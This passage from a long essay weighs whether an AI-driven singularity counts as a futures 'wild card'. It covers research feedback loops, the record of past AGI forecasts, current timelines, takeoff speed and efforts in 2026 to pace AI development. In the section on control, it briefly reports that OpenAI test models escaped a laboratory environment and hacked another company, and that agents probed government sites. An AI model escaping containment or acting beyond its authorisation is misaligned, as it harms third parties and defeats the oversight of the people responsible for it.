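| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
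| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the survey's 9% would already be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If productivity grew by a factor of only 1.2 over the first eight points and by the remaining factor of 3.3 over the last eight, the recent gain would be 15% a point, at the threshold.

So the conclusion that the loop is still too weak is more likely right than wrong, but the margin is not known. When an earlier version of the paper appeared in July, two of its authors, who work at METR, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

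### The case for an explosion after full automation

Chan and colleagues, in a paper published on September 28, 2026, are more worried about the next few years. The co-authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark have access to data that outsiders lack, but their companies also have a stake in how people see their progress.

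They agree that AI has not reached the threshold and say newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Their own argument is about what would happen if AI could do all of the research. They estimate that a leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now.

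The outcome depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also lets the company run twice as many artificial researchers. The table shows the consequences, assuming for simplicity that twice as many researchers do research twice as fast.

| r | Extra difficulty of each doubling | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
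|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer | 57 months |
| 1.0 | 2 times | the same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 28% shorter | 19 days |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

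The figures for r are not very reliable. Ho and Whitfill say that research on the question has used flawed data and models. For language models, they estimated research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and their ranges for r extend below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, at which progress would neither accelerate nor fade. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish an r of 0.8, at which progress would slow, from an r of 1.2, at which it would accelerate explosively.

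### Bottlenecks

Both groups take seriously the possibility that something other than research labour, most likely computing power, would limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same machines. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, improvements in software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether experiments must grow that way. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones well, and better methods might make these predictions more reliable.

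Some algorithms also help only when a company has enough computers to use them. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) · T

With 100 units of compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more compute. Past progress in algorithms has favoured large-scale training, which gives this model some support, though the real limit is probably less abrupt.

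Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This is harder in biology, where many experiments have to wait for living things to grow. The longest training runs last three months or more, which sets a lower limit on Ord's generation time unless laboratories find ways to improve a finished model without retraining it.

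Money could relieve some of these bottlenecks. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their simple simulation automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, and the evidence from 2026 leaves that step in doubt. Factories and power stations also take years to build.

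### What would settle the matter

The missing quantity is how much a better model adds to research. A laboratory could measure it by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing budget, and comparing the improvements they find. If the two models were five index points apart, the teams with the newer model would have to achieve about twice as much as the others to meet the threshold of 15% a point. At the 9% a point estimated from the survey, they would achieve only about one and a half times as much. The teams would have to work on real training problems for long enough to use up the easy gains.

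Laboratories could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. These figures would improve estimates of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for both, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

If the supply of computers slowed, researchers could test whether AI is speeding up its own progress without the laboratories' cooperation. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and shortages of power or capital could also slow construction. On the figures above, growth in training compute adds about 9 or 10 points a year to Epoch's index, and better algorithms add about 7. If compute stopped growing and AI added nothing extra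 to research, the index should rise by only about 7 points a year. If the index still rose by 15 or more, AI-led research would be the most likely explanation.

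## How reliable the dates have been, and what forecasters say now

People have published dates for the arrival of thinking machines since 1950, and some of those dates have passed and can be checked. The table lists twelve claims by eight forecasters. The forecasters include Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and three whom Armstrong and Sotala (2012) use as examples in *How We're Predicting AI*: the mathematician Alan Turing, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the futurist J. Storrs Hall.

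| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A computer fools 30% of judges in five minutes of conversation | 2000 | Failed; came true by 2025 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Failed |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Failed |
| 1988 | Moravec | A supercomputer reaches 10^13 operations a second, his estimate for the brain | 2010 | Met early |
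| 1993 | Vinge | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| 1999 | Moravec | Robots that reason as well as people | about 2040 | Open |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | 2019 | Failed |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
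| 2005 | Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| 2007 | Schmidhuber | An "Omega point" | 2040 | Too vague |
| 2011 | Hall | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Failed |

Turing's milestone arrived about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took one model for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 concerns a harder version of the test. He publicly bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every candidate.

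By Kurzweil's own later figures, $1,000 bought less than a thousandth of the computing he had forecast for 2019. Moravec's hardware forecast came true early, but he allowed for a supercomputer and used a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

The record looks bad partly because of when people check it. A forecast that is too early is proved wrong as soon as its date passes, but one that is too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens. Optimists also publish more. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently expected human-level AI no earlier than the 2010s. They were right, but few people quote them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts. It concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

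### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. By this rule, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, so his prediction counts as having already failed even though the range runs to 2030.

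The dates often differed by fifty years. Even so, 34 of the 95, or 36%, were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the following half-century, only 20% would have fallen in any ten-year span. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to refute it during the forecaster's career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

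A spreadsheet error produced Armstrong and Sotala's still-cited finding that experts did no better than anyone else. They had counted 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in the 16-to-25-year band. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they mistook a column about how a person arrived at a prediction for one about whether that person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

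| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers gave much the same dates as futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. Perhaps the AGI researchers knew more, or perhaps people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The numbers are too small to give much support to either explanation.

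The error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's test of another claim, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall in that range by chance, so the claim is a poor description of forecasters in general.

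Armstrong and Sotala use psychological research on which tasks experts do well to explain why skill at forecasting AGI would be hard to acquire. Experts do best when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI may never in their lifetime get the kind of correction that someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain gets hundreds of times a year.

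### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to test than most, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of them for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of the predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 independently, and in 2013 he reported that they rated only a little over 40% as true or weakly true.

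Much of that gap comes from loose wording. If Kurzweil predicts that people will "commonly" use some device, whether he is right can depend on whether "commonly" means a tenth of them or half. An author will naturally pick the kinder reading. But the volunteers' figure is not bad for a list of specific claims made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded odd in 1999.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. He does not seem to have published a comparable list of grades, but a second group of volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false, in results Armstrong published in 2020. Kurzweil's accuracy therefore fell sharply when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty, and he made his forecast for 2045 forty years ahead. In his favour, he has a model, and Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* concludes from five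 case studies, Kurzweil among them, that models generally do better than expert judgement.

### The current forecasts

Four groups now publish dates that journalists and planners often quote. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on shorter-term questions. Its dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of its two questions by July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, builds its own models and published its newest dates on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5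 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues).

| Source | Event | Condition | Date | Asked or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts | Same | Same | 50% by 2042, reportedly | 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
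| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI passes a fixed set of tests | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | A "general AI system" passes a harder set, including a long Turing test and a robotics task | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
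| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The institute's panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team in the world and no AI.

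AI Impacts has moved its date earlier since 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), its first survey, in 2016, gave a median of 2061, which was 45 years away. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the event 37 years away, and the 2023 respondents put it 24 years away. The gap therefore shrank by 21 years in seven, contrary to the joke that AI is always the same distance away. However, 24 years is within the 16-to-25-year range that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s. The reported 2042 and both of the institute's dates also fall within that range, so these estimates may be sound, but they are also typical.

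The Metaculus date for general AI fell from about 2040 at the start of 2023 to the early 2030s within months, and has stayed near there. The institute's panel began only in 2025, so it cannot show a trend since 2023. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

### How wording and conditions move the dates

AI Impacts produced the clearest example of a wording effect. In 2023 it asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. The answer was 2116 when it asked when every *occupation* would become fully automatable. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, since both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a nursery teacher when they read "occupation" and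 something smaller when they read "task".

The form of the question also affects the dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year that matches a given probability and others for the probability at a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. Grace (2025) writes in *FAQ* that the survey keeps all these versions because earlier rounds showed how sensitive the answers were. She also points out that the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year. That makes the trend more trustworthy than any single date, although the pool of respondents changed in the 2023 round, which invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. About 15% of those invited took part.

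The institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of 80%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which must happen after 2050. Comparing 2050 directly with the Metaculus date of 2032 therefore understates the disagreement.

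For some questions, the experts forecast how the panel itself will answer in the future. A critic who writes as titotal objected to the institute's first report, and a commenter describes the resulting correction in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute had treated 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer because they were certain that 23 panellists in 100 would say so, or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would, and only in the second case can the figure be used as a probability of rapid progress.

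A median can also differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is after 2029. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built their widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, around their most likely year, and afterwards had to add a note that their medians had been somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was 2028 at the time.

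### The AI Futures Project's changes of date

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in more detail than the others, so its revisions show what a model of this kind depends on. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

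By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. This horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need a horizon of only one year instead of three, because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

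The latest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so Lifland and colleagues calculate

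1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

as the speed-up due to AI. Epoch's index, which covers released models from all companies, had shown no such acceleration up to September. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and could include models that the company had not released.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues take this as a sign that their model was wrong and are still working out why. Meanwhile, their extrapolations from the new figures put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, and an error in either would move several of the dates together.

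Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports complaints from both sides. One sceptic thought too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, wants far more concrete evidence. Cotra is nonetheless among the most alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

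Others looking at the same events expect later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that it handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than in benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam has little data from Anthropic, the one company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they examined. But acceleration at one company isn't enough to support a forecast for the whole field, and Naam's evidence is a good reason to put the odds for 2027 lower than the AI Futures Project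 does.

### From AGI to the singularity

None of the dates in the table is for the singularity itself. A forecaster has to add at least four steps to get from the date of an automated coder to the date of the singularity.

1. AI must become good at choosing research directions, as well as at writing code.
2. Once AI does the research, the feedback loop must be strong enough to sustain an acceleration.
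3. The acceleration must last long enough to produce superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence must change the world outside the laboratory, at a pace that factories, laws and biology allow.

If a forecaster is certain of the automated coder and gives each of the four later steps an 80% chance, the probability of the singularity is 0.8^4, or 41%. A forecaster who starts from AGI can skip the first step but still needs the other three.

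Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence could also take years. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 how soon machines that greatly surpass people would follow machines that match them. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. A straight line between those points gives an even chance after about 19 years. Adding that to AI Impacts' median of 2047 puts superintelligence in about 2066. Adding medians is crude, but it shows how much the date depends on the delay. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects a short delay, since it gives substantial odds to both its superhuman researcher and its expert-beating AI arriving before 2028.

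AI Impacts has come closest to asking about the singularity itself. In 2022 it asked respondents about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That estimate has no date attached, and it leaves open a substantial chance that AGI would not lead to a singularity.

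People in the field often leave out the steps. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is an example.

The researchers interviewed for it used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" to mean much the same thing. Nearly all were willing to discuss such an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed greatly on when it would come and how fast it would be. Mowshowitz is more careful and distinguishes three dates: when a system exists, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions stop mattering.

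Vinge defined the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so these forecasts can be compared with his more directly. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. Nobody built a superhuman mind before 2005, and the window has four years left. AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would probably meet his definition, and the AI Futures Project gives that a 35–65% chance before 2028. The Metaculus date for general AI, 2032, is just outside the window, and the survey dates are more than a decade past it. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an audience of AI researchers that if they fell short, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves". If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2032, his 1993 forecast will have been off by two years, which would be remarkably good by the standards of this field.

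### Whether such forecasting is flawed in principle

Some critics think that better data or wording could not help. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, calls forecasting of this kind "conceptually and logically flawed" and uses Kurzweil as his main example. Kurzweil writes that things *will* happen, as if history obeyed a law. Horner replies that Kurzweil has mistaken a temporary, local trend for a universal principle and ignored whatever might limit it. He also objects on moral grounds that people who believe the future is fixed stop thinking of technology as something they can choose to shape.

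The philosopher Karl Popper had made a stricter logical argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends on what people will come to know, which nobody can know in advance. For example, anyone who could predict an invention in full detail would already have invented it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not necessarily its date. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of known work will take, as when a studio announces the release date of a video game. They are bad at estimating when somebody will have a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. A date for AGI is therefore only as reliable as the case that the remaining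 work is grind. Progress through larger models and more data has made that case stronger than it was in 2012, but not conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly even when overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

Horner's complaint about inevitability applies more to Kurzweil than to the newer forecasters. The AI Futures Project makes its dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Its members publish the dates partly to persuade people to choose a slowdown, so they treat the future as something people can change.

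In practical reply to both critics, a forecaster can state a probability and a date, and others can later score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 an 80% chance and another gives it 40%, they score 0.04 and 0.36 if it arrives by then, and 0.64 and 0.16 if it does not.

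| | It happens | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who said 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Forecaster who said 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

This answers the charge that such claims are empty, but it doesn't show that anyone is good at making them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% will still be wrong one time in five, so a single event like the singularity cannot separate skill from luck. Some forecasters have built up a record on questions that resolve sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a test about a year earlier, however, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are the kind a planner most needs. Nobody has yet shown that skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead.

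Scoring a forecast also requires an event that outsiders can recognise. Vinge's window has no stated probability, and Kurzweil's 2045 depends on a billionfold increase in intelligence that nobody knows how to measure. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is much better in that its date is about a year away. But it depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its researchers, and a company could come to prefer that without dismissing anyone or telling the public.

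## Whether the singularity still fits the definition of a wild card

A wild card is by definition unlikely, so superhuman AI doesn't qualify for a forecaster who gives it even odds of arriving within a few years. The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen raised a more general doubt about the label in her 2006 paper *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* She found that many of the wild cards described in the literature were gradual changes. She kept the term for rapid changes and recommended weak signals as a way to notice both kinds in advance. Hines, who teaches foresight in Houston, agrees with her and thinks that people surprised by a gradual change may simply not have been paying attention.

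By this standard the singularity is a poor candidate for a wild card. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, so a singularity in 2030 would come after 65 years of warnings. Vinge and Kurzweil later published dates for it, and Epoch's index of AI capability has risen fairly steadily for two years.

Steinmüller defends the label in his chapter in Tan and Hoo. He links surprise to low perceived probability, and points out that after an event it is easy to claim that it was likely all along and that only poor perception hid it. But planners work before the event, when their perception is still poor. For Steinmüller, the main point of wild cards is to accept that everybody has blind spots and to overcome at least some of them. On this view, the objection that people are blind to gradual change becomes a reason to use wild cards.

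He also treats gradual change as a possible cause of wild cards, whereas Hiltunen treats it as the alternative to them. In his example, global warming raises the temperature slowly until it passes a tipping point, and then the circulation of the atmosphere or the oceans may change suddenly. AI could follow the same course if its contribution to research grew a little each year until the feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Steady progress so far therefore doesn't show that the singularity would be gradual.

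### Whose estimate of the probability counts

If perceived probability is the test, whether the singularity is still a wild card depends on whose estimate is used. Scott Aaronson, who guessed that human-level AI would take centuries, can consistently call a singularity before 2050 a wild card, while the AI Futures Project cannot. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts fall in between. They give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. If each of the three further steps to a singularity has an 80% chance, the chance of a singularity by then is 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 20%, and lower if the steps take long. People buy insurance against much smaller risks, but the definitions don't specify whether 20% is "relatively low".

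Oliver Markley, an emeritus professor of foresight at Houston, suggested in 2011 that futurists should also consider credibility, meaning how far people accept that the event could happen. Hines describes the four resulting types, all high-impact.

| Markley's type | Probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High |
| II | High | Low |
| III | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High |

Type I is the classic wild card. In Type II, only experts see the event coming. Hines thinks that climate change began as Type I and is now Type III, because the public has heard of it but still argues about it. Markley's reasons why people may reject a probable event include disinformation, censorship, taboo and the forecaster's poor reputation. Reputation probably matters most for the singularity, because every missed date, beginning with Herbert Simon's forecast for 1985, has made the next forecaster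 easier to dismiss.

But the scheme assumes that the experts' estimate is correct, and experts on AI disagree. Low credibility can also be deserved. In 2011, supporters of Andrea Rossi's cold fusion could have called it a Type II event, but the people who doubted it were right.

J. P. DeMeritt, who comes from emergency management, suggested a more practical approach in a comment on Hines's article, which is for planners to start by asking who the event would surprise. He finds it hard to get people to acknowledge the risk of hurricanes, even in hurricane season, until one is in the Gulf. These people know that hurricanes happen, but they plan as if none were coming.

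Whether the singularity is a wild card therefore depends on the estimate built into the plan. If the pension fund in the earlier example assumes 40 years of normal wages in its projections, it gives the singularity a probability of zero, even if every trustee privately expects AGI by 2035. The singularity is then still a wild card for that fund. Some futurists would call it a "black elephant", a widely predicted event that people dismiss as unlikely until it happens and then call unpredictable.

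### Soft and hard takeoff

Petersen defines wild cards as events that are too large or arrive too fast for social systems to respond effectively. But in a passage Hines quotes, he mentions only speed when explaining why wild cards surprise everyone. He also writes in *Wild Cards* that people respond relatively well when events come at predictable rates. Whether the singularity qualifies therefore depends mainly on how long the transition takes.

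A soft takeoff would take years, and Vinge (2005) thought people might not even agree on when it began or ended. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec as writers who expect a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge compared its onset to that of an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. It could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race.

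The table compares transitions of different lengths with the time that institutions need to act. The entries are rough judgements.

| Length of transition | Who could act before it ended | Can social systems respond in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | A laboratory's own staff, perhaps | No |
| 18 months | Company boards, and regulators who already have the powers | Only in part |
| 5 years | Most parliaments | Yes, if they start early |
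| 20 years | Schools and pension systems | Yes |

Chan and colleagues think AI progress might become ten times faster than today about 18 months after research is fully automated. The European Union took more than twice as long, over three years, to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Only a transition at least as fast as the one Chan and colleagues describe meets Petersen's requirement.

### A cascade of smaller events

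Institutions that have enough time to adapt to each change can still fail if the changes come close together. The futurist Marcus Barber made this point in 2006 with what he called cascading discontinuity sets. In such a set, no single event is a wild card, but a series of smaller, unplanned events eventually uses up the system's ability to cope, with the same outcome as one large event.

Suppose a country can retrain 100,000 workers a year, and AI eliminates 60,000 jobs in each of five industries. If the losses come in one industry a year, the country can retrain everyone affected. If they all come within 18 months, 300,000 people need retraining and there are places for only 150,000.

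Similarly, Petersen thinks an environmental crisis that most people see as gradual could easily produce a variety of wild cards. Barber's series can begin without a great shock, unlike the one Steinmüller describes, in which the break-up of the Soviet Union set off further wild cards, including wars in the Caucasus.

With hindsight, almost any crisis looks like a series of smaller events, so a planner could apply Barber's idea to anything. To prevent this, the planner has to state the system's capacity beforehand, such as the 100,000 places in the example, and then count the demands on it. Barber's idea then describes a soft takeoff better than Hiltunen's two categories do, because she would class the job losses as gradual change, which is accurate but leaves out the overload.

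### Control over the pace in 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described their work much as Petersen describes wild cards, as something no single group can control. They wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond their ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

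A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked another company. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories also disagreed about whether pacing could work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought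 deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is therefore good evidence that insiders think nobody controls the pace now, but it does little to show that anybody could.

Some companies then slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September until it was confident of additional safeguards. These pauses show that a laboratory can control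 its own pace for a while, but competitors had no obligation to follow.

Governments moved towards coordination but did not reach it, as none of their measures sets a pace for the whole field. Late in September, after a summit, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It followed the letter by about nine weeks, which is quick for a political response but some 15 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours.

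An agreement to slow down would need a way to check that everyone kept to it. If six companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9^6, or 53%. If inspections raised each company's chance to 98%, the combined chance would be 89%. The tools that the signatories asked for could therefore make a large difference, but until they exist, the singularity still passes Petersen's test of control.

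Vinge doubted that bans on research could work. He hoped instead that technology to amplify human intelligence might let researchers keep up with events and retain some control, even if it did not slow them. His friend Mike Gannis objected that millions of years of evolution had left people with violent tendencies, whereas engineers could design machines without them. Vinge accepted the danger and wanted as many people as possible to share in the technology, so that no small group would become superhuman alone.

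### Surprise at the arrival and at the consequences

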